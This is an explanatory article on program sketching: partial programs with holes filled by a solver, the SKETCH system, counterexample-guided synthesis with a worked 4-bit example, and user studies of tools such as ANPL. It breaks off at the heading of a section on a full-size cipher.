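# Programs and plans with holes: specifying intent by leaving parts for a machine to fill

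## What a program with holes is and who decides what

In program sketching, a person writes part of a program, marks the places left blank, and has a machine fill them. A test or a proof then checks whether the finished program does what the person asked for. Sketching belongs to program synthesis, the branch of computer science that tries to produce programs automatically from a statement of what they should do. The first users of sketching wrote ciphers and other short, intricate routines, where a programmer often knows the general plan but gets the details wrong. Researchers have also applied this division of labour to agents, with a person writing some steps of a plan and a system that has learned to act supplying the others.

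The smallest example has a single blank. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, an overview of the method by its main developer, calls it the "Hello World" of sketching, after the first program that beginners write in a new language:

```
harness void main(int x) {
    int y = x * ??;
    assert y == x + x;
}
```

The program takes an integer x, multiplies it by an unknown constant, `??`, and stores the result in y. The next line is an assertion, a condition that must hold whenever the program reaches it. The keyword `harness` marks the entry point, where the program receives its inputs. Solar-Lezama's synthesizer, SKETCH, replaces `??` with 2 and returns the completed program.

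A *sketch* is a partial program or plan of this kind, and its *hole*, written `??`, is a marked place that a machine must fill. The *fixed part* is everything the machine may not change, here the multiplication, the variable x and the assignment to y. The *filler* is whatever fills the hole, which in SKETCH is a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. A *completion* is the resulting program, here with `y = x * 2`. The *specification*, here the assertion, states what a completion must do, and the *checker* is the procedure that tests or proves that a completion meets it. If the filler had proposed 3, the checker could have returned x = 1 as a *counterexample*, an input for which the program computes 3 but the specification requires 2.

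Holes can take more than numbers. A *generator* describes the set of code fragments that a filler may put in a hole, and `??` is the simplest generator because it admits only constants. Suppose a programmer wants to swap two words x and y without a spare register. They remember that the trick is to repeatedly assign the exclusive-or of x and y (a word with a 1 wherever the two differ) to one of the variables, but they have forgotten which variable to assign at each step. Writing the generator `{| x | y |}` on the left of each assignment lets the filler choose only between those two variables. The solver finds that assigning to y, then x, then y works.

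The doubling program involved three separate decisions. The programmer decided that y comes from multiplying x by a constant, and the solver decided which constant. The programmer also decided what gets checked, partly through the assertion and partly through the range of inputs. SKETCH checks integers only up to a bound that the programmer sets when running the tool, and its guarantee doesn't extend beyond that bound.

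### Sketch and specification

The programmer fixes how the program computes y in the line with the hole, and what y must equal in the assertion below it. The assertion would stay the same if the program computed y by addition or by shifting x one bit to the left. A reader can easily confuse the two because they are in the same file and use the same notation.

Keeping the specification separate from the plan helps when one of them changes. *Programming by Sketching for Bit-Streaming Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Rabbah and colleagues, 2005) introduced sketching with StreamBit, a system for programs that manipulate streams of bits. Its running example drops every third bit from a stream. The specification is a *reference program*, a simple, slow program that does this. The sketch outlines a faster plan that shifts some bits within each machine word by one position, then some by two, and so on. The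 machine works out which bits to move at each step. To drop the second bit of every three instead, the programmer edits the reference program and leaves the sketch unchanged.

A programmer can also keep the specification and change the sketch. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) uses a loop that checks one bit at a time to specify the task of counting the 1-bits in a word. It then gives two quite different sketches for that task. One adds up neighbouring groups of bits in parallel, with the masks and shift distances left as holes. The other repeatedly clears the rightmost 1-bit until the word is zero. For the parallel sketch on 16-bit words, the solver returned shifts of 1, 2, 8 and 4 positions, where the textbook version has 1, 2, 4 and 8. The solver's order is correct and just as efficient, and neither the sketch nor the specification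 required the textbook order.

Both are partial statements of intent, but they are partial in different ways. A sketch omits details that the programmer does not know or does not care to write. In *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama remarks that one of his sketches, for a routine that makes parallel threads wait for one another, expresses the programmer's ignorance as well as the programmer's insight. The programmer lists the operations each thread has to perform but leaves open their order and the conditions under which they run.

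A specification omits the method, and often much of the behaviour. Solar-Lezama's course notes, *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018), specify the doubling function with three tests: 5 must give 10, 7 must give 14, and 3 must give 6. These tests also admit the function 2x + (x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7), which returns 11 for the input 4. If the program must also fit the sketch `x * ??`, only the constant 2 passes the tests. The fixed part of the sketch rules out wrong programs that the tests alone would accept.

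Without such help, weak tests are a hazard. Solar-Lezama and colleagues report that a 1996 release of the Blowfish cipher passed every test case despite a faulty type conversion that, in many cases, discarded two thirds of the encryption key. Ciphers of this family can encrypt and decrypt a file correctly even when the programmer has coded them wrongly, so comparing the original file with the decrypted one does not reveal the error.

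A programmer can also write a loose specification on purpose. In one example from Solar-Lezama, the specification allows any linear expression in x and y whose value is at least 2x + y and at most 2x + y + 2. The expression can therefore be 2x + y plus a constant of 0, 1 or 2. SKETCH returned 2x + y. A programmer who preferred 2x + y + 1 would have had to include that preference in the specification.

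### One formula, two quantifiers

Solar-Lezama states the whole task of completing a sketch in one line:

∃φ ∀σ Q(φ, σ)

Here φ (phi) assigns a value to every hole in the sketch, σ (sigma) is an input, and Q(φ, σ) is true when the program filled in according to φ meets its specification on σ. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", so the formula means that some filling φ makes Q(φ, σ) true for every input σ. In the doubling sketch, φ amounts to one number and σ is the value of x, so a small table can show part of the problem.

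| Constant in the hole | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| 1 | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| 2 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 3 | holds | fails | fails | fails |

The formula is true if at least one row has no failures, and the row for 2 has none. Some inputs rule out more constants than others. Zero times anything is zero, so a checker that tried only x = 0 would accept every constant in the table.

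The order of the quantifiers matters because the same constant must work for every input. Suppose the programmer had written `y = x + ??` and kept the assertion. Each input x has a value that would work, namely x itself, but the hole must be 1 for the input 1 and 2 for the input 2. No single constant works for both, so the sketch has no completion. The solver can report the failure, but it cannot change the plus to a times because the plus is in the fixed part.

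One can also read the formula as a game, as Solar-Lezama does. An angelic player fills the holes and tries to keep the program from failing, while a demonic adversary picks the inputs and tries to make it fail. Completing the sketch means finding a strategy with which the angelic player always wins. That player's choice at a hole may depend only on the hole's position in the program, not on the input or on anything the program has computed so far. If the player could see x, it would win at `x + ??` by answering x every time. Because it can't, it must choose one constant for all inputs, so the synthesizer can write that constant into the finished code.

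Q is particularly simple when the specification is a reference program. Solar-Lezama and colleagues treat the reference program P and the sketch S as functions on bits, with the hole values c as extra inputs to S, and look for a c such that P(x) = S(x, c) for every x. Because c and x both range over finite sets, trying every combination would in principle settle whether such a c exists. The sets are far too large for that (some sketches have more than 2³⁰⁰ possible fillings), so SKETCH relies on counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a loop that uses each failed proposal to narrow the search.

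### From derivation to search

Before sketching, much of the work on program synthesis relied on proof. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025), a student review of the field, traces this approach to Cordell Green, who framed synthesis as theorem proving in 1969, and to Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger in the following decades. In *deductive synthesis*, the user writes a complete specification as a theorem, ∀x ∃z R(x, z), meaning that every input x has an output z that satisfies the required relation R(x, z). The system constructs a proof that shows how to find z, and extracts the program from the proof.

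One example is a function that decides whether a number n is less than or equal to every element of a list. The proof is by induction on the list. For an empty list, the answer is true because no element can violate the condition. For a non-empty list, the proof compares n with the first element and uses the result assumed for the rest. That assumed result becomes a recursive call in the program.

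Other systems in this tradition rewrite the specification into efficient code step by step, using rules that preserve its meaning. Either way, the derivation ensures that the program meets the specification, so the user doesn't need to check it separately. But the user needs a complete formal specification, and Arnania and colleagues judge that writing one is often at least as hard as writing the code. A rewriting system also needs rules for each subject it handles, and can only find programs that those rules can produce.

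StreamBit was halfway between derivation and search. Its users could write a sketch, a plan with gaps, but the system still worked by rewriting, and each sketch acted as an extra rule that overrode the compiler's own rules at a chosen stage. In one afternoon, a programmer used it to produce a version of DES, an older encryption standard, that nearly matched the fastest public implementation. But Solar-Lezama and colleagues admitted a year later that only one of StreamBit's developers could write non-trivial sketches.

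The SKETCH system of 2006 searches for programs instead of deriving them from rules. Its sketches look like ordinary programs with pieces missing. The solver searches all the fillings that the holes allow, and the checker rejects the wrong ones. Le Goues (2020) notes in her lecture slides that search needs only an interpreter for the candidate programs, whereas derivation needs a sufficient set of axioms.

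The drawback is that the guarantee covers only the input sizes the system checked. Solar-Lezama and colleagues sketched Karatsuba's algorithm, a fast way of multiplying large integers, and their system completed and verified the sketch for 12-bit numbers. The resulting algorithm is correct at every size, but a programmer has to prove that separately to be sure of it.

The check doesn't depend on where a filling came from, so other machines can take the solver's place. Within its stated bounds, a solver can find a filling that works on every input or establish that none exists. A language model generates probable code, often from a description in ordinary language, as Arnania and colleagues describe, and any assurance that the code is correct has to come from the check that follows. A trained agent uses what it has learned to settle an open branch, as in ALisp, a language by Andre and Russell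 that Solar-Lezama and colleagues cite among earlier work on partial programs. Its decision at such a *choice point* can vary with the situation, unlike a constant in a hole.

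## Deciding what to fix and what to leave open

Writing a sketch takes four steps: state the strategy, mark the details one can't or needn't work out, limit what each hole may hold, and write the specification. Suppose a programmer wants to isolate the rightmost 0-bit of a word, that is, to produce a word whose only 1 is in that bit's position. For the 4-bit word 0011 the answer is 0100. A loop can test the bits one by one, but there is a trick that takes only three instructions. It relies on the fact that adding 1 to a binary number turns the run of 1s at its right-hand end into 0s and the next 0 into a 1. In Solar-Lezama's example, the programmer remembers that the trick involves adding a constant to x, inverting bits and taking a bitwise "and", but has forgotten the details. They write down what they remember:

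```
~(x + ??) & (x + ??)
```

Here `~` inverts every bit of a word, and `&` gives a 1 only where both words have one. The fixed part contains the strategy, and two holes stand for the forgotten details. Each hole takes a one-word constant, so with 4-bit words there are 16 possible values per hole and 256 combinations. The slow loop is the specification. The solver fills the holes with 0 and 1, which gives `~x & (x + 1)`. For 0011, this computes `1100 & 0100` and returns 0100.

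A programmer can also keep the same sketch and change only the reference program to check whether the trick works for the rightmost 1-bit. The solver then returns `~(x - 1) & x`, which shows that the trick works there too.

Solar-Lezama and colleagues follow the same steps for a harder job, the initial permutation of the DES cipher, which rearranges 64 bits. The permutation is too irregular for a few shifts, and lookup tables for all of it would take too much space. But the programmer notices that after a simple first rearrangement, the two halves of the word must be processed in the same way. One set of tables can then serve both halves, which cuts table storage to a quarter. The programmer specifies that plan and leaves open the contents of the tables and the shifts in the first rearrangement. The programmer writes the hole for the shifts as `permute(x, 2)`, where the 2 limits the solver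 to two shift operations.

### Kinds of hole

SKETCH has only one basic hole, the unknown constant `??`, and builds the others from it. A yes/no constant can select between two statements. In a sketch for swapping two words without a spare register, each step is a choice of this kind:

```
if (??) x = x ^ y; else y = x ^ y;
```

The symbol `^` stands for exclusive-or. The programmer writes this line three times, and the three yes/no holes allow eight completions, few enough to try by hand. In the table, each completion starts with x = 0011 and y = 0101, so a correct swap must end with x = 0101 and y = 0011.

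| Variable assigned at each step | Final x | Final y | Swapped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, x, x | 0110 | 0101 | no |
| x, x, y | 0011 | 0110 | no |
| x, y, x | 0101 | 0011 | yes |
| x, y, y | 0110 | 0101 | no |
| y, x, x | 0011 | 0110 | no |
| y, x, y | 0101 | 0011 | yes |
| y, y, x | 0110 | 0101 | no |
| y, y, y | 0011 | 0110 | no |

Assigning to the same variable twice in a row undoes the first assignment, so only the two alternating orders work, and both work for every pair of words. The solver could have returned x, y, x instead of y, x, y because the specification constrains only the final values.

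The choice notation `{| x | y |}` shortens the line to `{| x | y |} = x ^ y`. Writing `repeat(3)` in front of a statement shortens the program further by making three copies of the statement, each with its own holes. If the copies shared one hole, all three would assign to x or all three to y, and neither completion swaps the words. The programmer can also leave the number of copies open with `repeat(??)`, up to a limit set when running the tool, or write `minrepeat` to ask for as few as possible. The swap needs at least three, because after two alternating assignments one variable still holds the exclusive-or of the original words.

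Programmers often need the same kind of hole in several places. They would normally put repeated code in a procedure, but SKETCH completes a procedure only once, so every call uses the same code. A named generator is completed separately for each call. Solar-Lezama illustrates the difference with a program that transposes an N × N matrix stored row by row in one long array. The programmer knows that the positions to read and write are both linear formulas in the row i and the column j, but doesn't want to work out which formula goes where. If one procedure supplied both formulas, the program could at best copy the matrix unchanged. With a generator, the solver uses N·i + j for one position and i + N·j for the other.

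He uses the same device for inserting a value into a binary tree. The code for smaller values is the same as the code for larger ones, except that some lines use the left child in one case and the right child in the other, and programmers easily mix them up. The sketch has one generator with a left-or-right choice at each of those places, and the solver completes it separately for the two cases.

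A generator can also call itself, and it then defines a grammar, a set of rules for building expressions of any size from smaller ones. *Using Program Synthesis for Social Recommendations* (2012) gives a short example, which in simplified notation reads:

```
expr = {| ?? | x | y | expr + expr |}
```

In this example, an expression is a constant, x, y, or the sum of two such expressions. The specification requires a result greater than 2x whenever y is positive, and a result of exactly 12 for x = 5 and y = 8. The solver returned x + x + 2. The expression y + 4 also gives 12 in that case, but it violates the first condition when x is large.

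Recursive generators suit a programmer who knows less about the solution. Someone who had forgotten the whole trick for isolating a bit could ask for any expression built from x, constants, addition, inversion and a few bitwise operations, nested at most three deep. Besides saving time, the depth limit rules out functions that no program can compute. Solar-Lezama describes a generator that calls itself x times and then returns `??`. Each depth has its own hole, so without a limit the solver could in effect choose a separate constant for every whole number x. SKETCH therefore treats any recursion past the limit as a failed assertion.

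Some newer systems also have holes that are filled using data. *Stochastic Summaries* (2026) uses sketches of probabilistic programs, which describe how a dataset might have arisen. To complete a sketch, the system looks for the missing expressions and numerical parameters that together make the observed data most likely. The specification therefore ranks completions instead of accepting or rejecting them.

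### A correct completion that the author didn't picture

The population-count sketch of Solar-Lezama and colleagues counts the 1s in a word by repeating a single line:

```
x = (x & ??) + ((x >> ??) & ??);
```

Each step shifts a copy of x to the right, uses masks to select bits from the original and the copy, and adds the results. For 16-bit words, the solver produced shifts of 1, 2, 8 and 4 positions, swapping the last two steps of the textbook program.

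Both orders correctly count the ten 1s in the word 0111 0001 1111 0011. After the first two steps, each group of four bits holds its own count, so the groups read 3, 1, 4 and 2. The textbook program then shifts by four positions to add neighbouring groups, which gives 4 and 6, and shifts by eight to add those. The solver's program shifts by eight first, which adds 3 to 4 and 1 to 2, and then shifts by four to add 7 and 3. Unusually, one of its masks keeps only three bits from each group of four, which is enough because no group can hold a count above 4 at this stage.

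The authors had in mind a divide-and-conquer method in which each step merges adjacent halves. The solver's different order does no harm, because the reference program determines the correct output for every 16-bit word and the solver could choose only how to compute it. A programmer who wanted the textbook order, perhaps so colleagues could recognise the code more easily, would have to write the shift distances into the fixed part.

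### Holes that are too narrow

If a generator leaves out a fragment that every correct program needs, the sketch has no completion. Solar-Lezama's example is a sketch for reversing a linked list, a chain of nodes in which each node points to the next. An efficient program redirects the pointers in a single pass through the list. The sketch creates a new list and puts a series of conditional pointer assignments inside a loop. It leaves open when the loop stops, when each assignment happens, and which pointer receives which value.

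The programmer has to define those choices by listing the memory locations that the program can reach from the old list and the new one. Solar-Lezama calls this set LOC and expects many programmers to forget to include `null`, the value that marks the end of a list. Every candidate fails without `null`, because reversal puts the first node last, and the last node's pointer must be `null`. With `null` in the set and a small limit on the list's length, the solver completes the sketch in less than a minute.

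With an ordinary bug, a programmer can run the code on a failing input and see where it goes wrong. When the tool can't complete a sketch, there is no finished program to run, and the failure could come from several different mistakes. The swap sketch has no completion if its author writes `repeat(2)`. A sketch can also fail because the tool unrolls a loop too few times, the specification contains an error, or the strategy can't work at all, as with doubling x by adding a constant. Solar-Lezama acknowledges that debugging a partial program can be harder than debugging a complete one, and he calls for tools that locate the mistake.

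A programmer can look for the cause by widening one generator at a time. But if several are too narrow, widening only one won't help, and each extra option enlarges the search.

### Holes that are too wide

The number of options depends little on how much code is missing. *JSKETCH* (2015), which brings sketching to Java, opens with a program whose only line multiplies an unknown 32-bit constant by either x or 0. That line has 2³³ completions, about 8.6 billion. In one version of the list-reversal sketch, the programmer specifies very little of the loop, yet each assignment has only 60 possibilities. Leaving a whole statement open can create fewer options than leaving one number open, if the programmer can list the statements that make sense there.

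Very wide holes can stall the search, and they can also admit completions that meet the specification but that the programmer doesn't want. Both risks appear in a sketch that Jacob Burnim, then a graduate student, wrote for computing Morton numbers. A Morton number combines two coordinates into one by alternating their bits, so that points close together usually get numbers close together. For x = 0011 and y = 0101 it is 00100111. Burnim's strategy first spreads out the bits of each word, leaving a gap after every bit, so that 0011 becomes 00000101 and 0101 becomes 00010001. It then moves the second word one place to the left and merges the two. A repeated block does the spreading:

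```
repeat(??) {
    in = (in | (in << ??)) & ??;
}
```

The symbol `|` gives a 1 where either word has one. Burnim left open the number of steps, the distance of each shift and every mask. In the full-size version, which combines two 16-bit words, a single mask has more than four billion possible values, and each bit of the result may depend on every hole. The solver may also include more steps than necessary. The resulting program would be slow but would still meet the specification, which compares only results.

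Burnim's second version adds the hint that each shift covers half the distance of the one before. Solar-Lezama reports that this version finishes much faster and always yields the program Burnim wanted.

Some hints help much more than others. When Solar-Lezama and colleagues added hints to the population-count sketch one at a time, fixing the number of steps cut the solving time from 1,594 seconds to 319. Stating that the first shift is 1 and that each later shift is a multiple of the one before cut it to 22 seconds. This more effective hint also rules out a correct order, 1, 2, 8, 4, because 4 is not a multiple of 8. The sketch can still be solved because the textbook order remains. If a sketch had only one correct completion, a hint that sounds just as natural could rule it out and make the sketch unsolvable.

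An overly wide hole is most dangerous when the specification is only a few examples, because the machine may then fill it with code that fits the examples but computes the wrong thing. The programmer can reduce this risk by adding examples or by writing more of the program, which is often less work. *Program Sketching with Live Bidirectional Evaluation* (2019) took a set of standard synthesis problems and supplied part of each program, usually the simplest case of a recursive function. The partial program and its examples together were often shorter than the examples needed without it.

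### Evidence from users

Only one of StreamBit's developers could write non-trivial sketches for it, and Solar-Lezama and colleagues blame the system's design. Because each sketch acted as a rewriting rule, users often had to split one idea into several rules that depended on each other. Newcomers also had to learn an unfamiliar programming language. SKETCH removed these obstacles, and its designers hoped that anyone who could write the finished program could also sketch it.

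The early evidence for that hope is thin. Solar-Lezama's overview measures solving times on 18 representative problems. Students in a graduate programming class at Berkeley wrote nine of them, so people other than the developers could write working sketches. But he selected problems that the solver could finish within 15 minutes, and the overview doesn't report how many students tried and failed. He calls the lack of analysis of programmers' productivity one of the work's "great omissions" and says filling it would take user studies. He also considers sketching a poor match for linked data structures such as lists and trees, because programmers have to write a lot of routine code before the solver can help, and the sketches don't capture their strong intuitions about how the pointers should move.

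A much larger test came with language models. Huang, Nan and colleagues (2023), in *ANPL*, present a system in which the user writes the control flow in exact, Python-like code and describes each hole in ordinary language. A slightly reworded version of one of their programs reads:

```
def quarters(grid):
    "split the grid into four along its central dividing lines"

def main(grid):
    parts = quarters(grid)
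    return "find the part with more than one colour"(parts)
```

The language model reads the whole program but can write only the two missing functions, so it cannot change how the user passes data from one function to the next.

A hole of this kind has no generator, so the model may write any code at all. The user therefore cannot forget to include a `null`, but only the description keeps out unwanted code. Other systems restrict the model. In *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), for example, each hole accepts only one kind of expression, and the system blocks output that doesn't fit. In ANPL, the user finds errors by inspecting each hole's inputs and outputs. They can then reword the description, split the hole into smaller ones, or supply example inputs with their correct outputs. If they supply examples, the model writes ten candidates and the system keeps those that match.

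Huang and colleagues tested ANPL on 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Nineteen Python programmers worked out the rules themselves and then tried to produce programs that applied them. Each puzzle went to one programmer, who tried both ANPL and ordinary conversation with the same model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The order was random, and the programmer had about 30 minutes for each method. The programmers spent 440 hours on the study in total.

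The programmers solved 75.0% of the puzzles with ANPL and 58.4% by conversation. Without corrections, they solved 23.5% and 16.8%, so most successes came from repairing a first attempt. Exact control flow seems to have mattered most on the harder puzzles. Among the programs that worked only in ANPL, 97.4% used loops or conditions, compared with 47.8% of those that worked in both systems.

ANPL's advantage shrinks under a stricter test. The study counted a program as correct if it gave the right answer on the puzzle's held-out grid, even if it failed on some of the example grids the programmer could see. If a program must also pass all the examples, Huang and colleagues' counts come to 227 of 400 puzzles (about 57%) for ANPL and 194 (about 49%) for conversation. The choice of participants may also have favoured ANPL, because the researchers began with a larger group and kept people who could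 operate the system correctly and wanted to continue.

Even within this selected group, results varied widely. The best participant solved 95.5% of their puzzles with ANPL and the worst 16.7%. The range for conversation was narrower, from 84.2% to 33.3%. Huang and colleagues take the wider range with ANPL as a sign that it requires some learning. The habit of breaking up a problem may carry over to other tools. Participants solved 62.5% of puzzles by conversation when they had already used ANPL on the same puzzle, and 54.5% when they started with conversation. Some of that gain could come from having a second attempt, but participants did slightly worse with ANPL when they used it second (74.5%) than first (75.5%).

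The participants usually corrected a badly filled hole by changing the sketch or its wording, and rarely by adding examples to the specification. Inspecting the data made up 47.5% of their interactions and editing the program 46.2%, which leaves about 6% for supplying correct inputs and outputs.

Two smaller trials, each with four participants, also favored ANPL. In one, Huang and colleagues hid the generated Python code to imitate users who can't read it. Participants solved 89.9% of the puzzles with ANPL and 37.2% by conversation, but they were experienced programmers repeating puzzles they had already solved with both systems. In the other, ANPL users solved all 20 interview-style programming problems, and conversation users solved 85%. All of these comparisons with human participants used a 2023 model. Today's models solve far more on the first attempt, so the size of ANPL's advantage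 may be different with them.

More recent studies compare new interfaces with coding agents that can write whole programs, though their participants are still mostly people who can program. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), for instance, compares its assistant with the coding agent Claude Code, using participants who knew Python well and used such agents at least a few times a week. *Code Semantic Zooming* (2025) tested CodeZoom, which lets a programmer steer an agent through pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and choose how much detail to spell out. CodeZoom has no marked holes, so it bears on sketching only indirectly.

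Twenty-six graduate students each used both CodeZoom and Claude Code alone, on tasks that included building a small game and adding a feature to an existing program. They rated the two about equally easy to use, and over 90% felt more in control of design decisions with CodeZoom. The largest difference was in how well they understood the programs they had just made. They answered 56% of multiple-choice questions about those programs correctly after using CodeZoom and 9% after using Claude Code alone.

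## Filling the holes with a solver

The sketch for isolating the rightmost 0-bit of a 32-bit word has 2⁶⁴ possible fillings, and trying them all would mean checking each on more than four billion inputs. CEGIS avoids most of this work by first finding a filling that works on a handful of inputs, then checking whether it works on the rest.

The loop has four steps:

1. Pick an input at random and start a collection with it.
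2. Ask a solver for a filling that gives the right output on every input in the collection. If there is none, stop, because the sketch has no completion.
3. Ask the checker for an input on which the completed program violates the specification. If there is none, return the program.
4. Add that counterexample to the collection and go back to step 2.

Every round adds a new input to the collection and rules out at least one filling, so the loop must end if the number of possible inputs or fillings is finite. Solar-Lezama credits the idea to a method for verifying large systems, in which a tool checks a simplified model and uses each false alarm to make the model more detailed. CEGIS similarly uses a small collection of inputs in place of the full set.

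### The loop by hand

With 4-bit words, the whole process is short enough to show in full. If the two holes are named a and b, the sketch is `~(x + a) & (x + b)`. Addition wraps around after 15, so 1111 + 0001 is 0000. There are 16 possible inputs and 256 ways to fill the two holes. The reference program returns 0000 for the input 1111, which has no 0-bit.

The solver may propose any filling that fits the inputs collected so far. In this run it proposes the largest remaining a, then the largest remaining b for that a. The checker reports the smallest input on which the proposal fails. The first input is 0.

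The rightmost 0-bit of 0000 is its last bit, so the correct output is 0001. When x is 0, the program computes `~a & b`, which has a 1 exactly where a has a 0 and b has a 1. The last output bit must be 1, so a must end in 0 and b must end in 1. The other three output bits must be 0, so at each of those positions a and b can have any of the four combinations of bits except 0 in a and 1 in b. This leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible fillings.

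The largest of these is a = 1110 and b = 1111, or (14, 15). The checker finds that this pair fails on the input 0001, for which the correct output is 0010. The program adds 14 to get 1111 and inverts that to 0000, so the result is 0000 whatever b is.

The collection now contains 0 and 1. Adding 1 to a changes only its last bit, because a ends in 0. But b ends in 1, so adding 1 turns that bit into 0 and carries into the next position, flipping the bit there. The output must have a 1 in that position, so both a and b must have a 0 there. The carry stops there, so the two leftmost positions still have three permitted combinations each, which leaves nine fillings.

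Inputs 3 and 7 repeat the argument, each time one position further to the left.

| Inputs collected | Fillings left | Proposal (a, b) | Smallest input on which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | (14, 15) | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 9 | (12, 13) | 3 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 3 | (8, 9) | 7 |
| 0, 1, 3, 7 | 1 | (0, 1) | none |

The last filling gives `~x & (x + 1)`, which is correct on all 16 inputs. Four inputs were enough to settle the eight unknown bits, but the checker had to cover all 16 before accepting the answer.

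If the solver had always proposed the smallest pair, it would have found (0, 1) right after the first input. If the checker had answered (14, 15) with the input 7 instead of 1, five fillings would have remained instead of nine.

### From program to formula

In SKETCH, the solver and the checker both work on *Boolean satisfiability* (SAT) problems. A SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the formula true. In the example, the variables are the bits of the two constants. Writing a₀ and b₀ for the last bits, the constraint from input 0 is:

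¬a₀ ∧ b₀ ∧ (a₁ ∨ ¬b₁) ∧ (a₂ ∨ ¬b₂) ∧ (a₃ ∨ ¬b₃)

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Each bracket rules out having 0 in a and 1 in b. After simplification, input 1 adds ¬a₁ ∧ ¬b₁.

SKETCH builds such formulas by running the program on symbols. Each variable holds an expression over the unknown bits instead of a number. At an `if`, the tool evaluates both branches and uses the condition to select between the results. It unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and adds an assertion that the loop needs no more iterations. Every assertion in the program then becomes a constraint on the holes.

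Torlak, in *Program Synthesis*, a set of lecture slides, gives a compact example. The sketch is `x << ??`, which shifts x to the left by an unknown distance, and the specification is x × 4. For the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the formula is:

(0 << n = 0) ∧ (1 << n = 4) ∧ (2 << n = 8)

The first part tells the solver nothing, because 0 stays 0 however far it moves. Either of the others forces n to be 2.

The formula now contains a short list of particular inputs instead of "for every input". *Synthesizing Programs with Constraint Solvers* (Bodik and Torlak, 2012) explains that this turns the two-quantifier problem into plain SAT. Problems of the form ∃φ ∀σ belong to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than SAT. CEGIS replaces such a problem with a series of SAT problems, for which fast solvers already exist.

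The checker uses the same translation, but it fixes the holes, treats the input as unknown, and searches for an input on which the program and the reference give different outputs. Bodik and Torlak illustrate how a formula can be solved in either direction with y = x + x, which a solver can use to find y = 6 from x = 3 or x = 3 from y = 6. The solver treats a hole as another unknown in the formula.

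Fixing the inputs also simplifies the search for a filling, because the reference program can be replaced by its known outputs, and how it computes them no longer matters. Solar-Lezama and colleagues therefore advise programmers not to rewrite a specification just to make it easier to solve.

The choice of translation makes a large difference to speed. Bodik and Torlak tested several on a sketch from a contest for graduate students. The task was to transpose a 4 × 4 matrix with an Intel instruction that picks four numbers out of two groups of four. The student who wrote the sketch planned two phases, each a series of these instructions, and left the positions and selections as holes. SKETCH found a program in under five minutes, whereas the student had once spent about half a day working it out by hand. With other translations and solvers, filling the holes in a version of this sketch took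 from 5 seconds to more than 10 minutes.

### When no filling exists

If the solver in step 2 returns "unsatisfiable", no filling works even on the inputs collected so far, so none can work on all inputs. A few inputs can be enough to show this. For example, the inputs 1 and 2 show that no constant makes `x + ??` double x. If the bit-isolation sketch had used the same constant in both places, input 0 would require the constant's last bit to be both 0 and 1, and the solver would reject the sketch in the first round.

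A solver can be useful even when it finds no solution. Bodik and Torlak note that a version of the matrix sketch with only one phase has none. The student, who had guessed that two phases would be enough, therefore could not have used fewer, at least in programs of the form the sketch allowed.

SKETCH first restricts each hole to a small range of values to keep the formula small, and tries a larger range if it finds no filling. An answer of "unsatisfiable" therefore means only that no filling exists within the limits SKETCH has tried so far.

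Some solvers can help the author find out why a sketch failed. Kodkod, which Bodik and Torlak use, can extract a minimal *unsatisfiable core*, a set of constraints that can't all be satisfied together but could be if any one were removed. If a tool traces those constraints back to lines of the program, the author knows which lines to check.

### Why a few inputs are usually enough

The loop would be of little use if it had to collect most of the possible inputs. Solar-Lezama hypothesizes that, for a given sketch, any filling that works on a certain small set of inputs works on every input. He calls this the *bounded observation hypothesis* and presents it as an empirical claim about the sketches people write.

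His example is a routine that removes an element from a doubly linked list, in which each node points both forwards and backwards. There are many possible lists, but the element to remove is always in the middle, at the front, at the end, or the only one in the list. A filling that works on one example of each case will probably work on every list.

The bit-isolation sketch fits the hypothesis too. The argument for 4-bit words works for any word length, using one input per bit position. For 32-bit words, the 32 inputs 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 2³¹ − 1 rule out all but one of the 2⁶⁴ fillings.

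One of Solar-Lezama's test problems shows how the hypothesis can fail. The sketch adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table whose entries are all holes. The pair (3, 5) determines only the entry for 3 + 5, not the other 255. Solar-Lezama writes that the number of iterations equals the number of inputs, though his chart gives 240, not 256. Perhaps the solver sets unknown entries to 0 by default. If the table holds 4-bit results, exactly 16 of its entries should be 0, and those would never produce a counterexample.

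If a hole can take unlimited values, the loop may never end. Another of Solar-Lezama's sketches requires a single whole number whose binary digits alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No such number exists, but for any finite set of positions there is a number with the right digits, so the solver can always propose another number that the checker will refute.

Solar-Lezama counted iterations on 30 problems. The iteration count grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of distinct completions, which explained about two thirds of the variation between problems (R² = 0.67). On his fitted line, each additional iteration corresponds to roughly 40,000 times as many completions, and a sketch with 2³⁰⁰ completions needs about 22 iterations. Many of the problems are easier and harder versions of the same few tasks, so they provide less evidence than 30 unrelated problems would.

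The number of distinct completions can be far smaller than the number of ways to fill the holes. One sketch had 259 five-bit holes, but so many combinations produced the same program that only about 4 × 10¹⁴ different expressions remained. One counterexample can eliminate a huge group of equivalent fillings. The number of iterations also depended little on chance, with a standard deviation between runs of two or less on 25 of the 30 problems.

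A small number of iterations doesn't guarantee a quick answer, however. In earlier tests, Solar-Lezama and colleagues' system needed 255 iterations for a checksum routine based on lookup tables but finished in 31 seconds. A sketch for the logarithm of a 24-bit word needed 52 iterations and took almost 17 minutes. The entries of the checksum tables are largely independent, so the solver can work them out more or less separately, whereas the unknown masks and shifts in the logarithm sketch act together on the same word.

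### A full-size cipher

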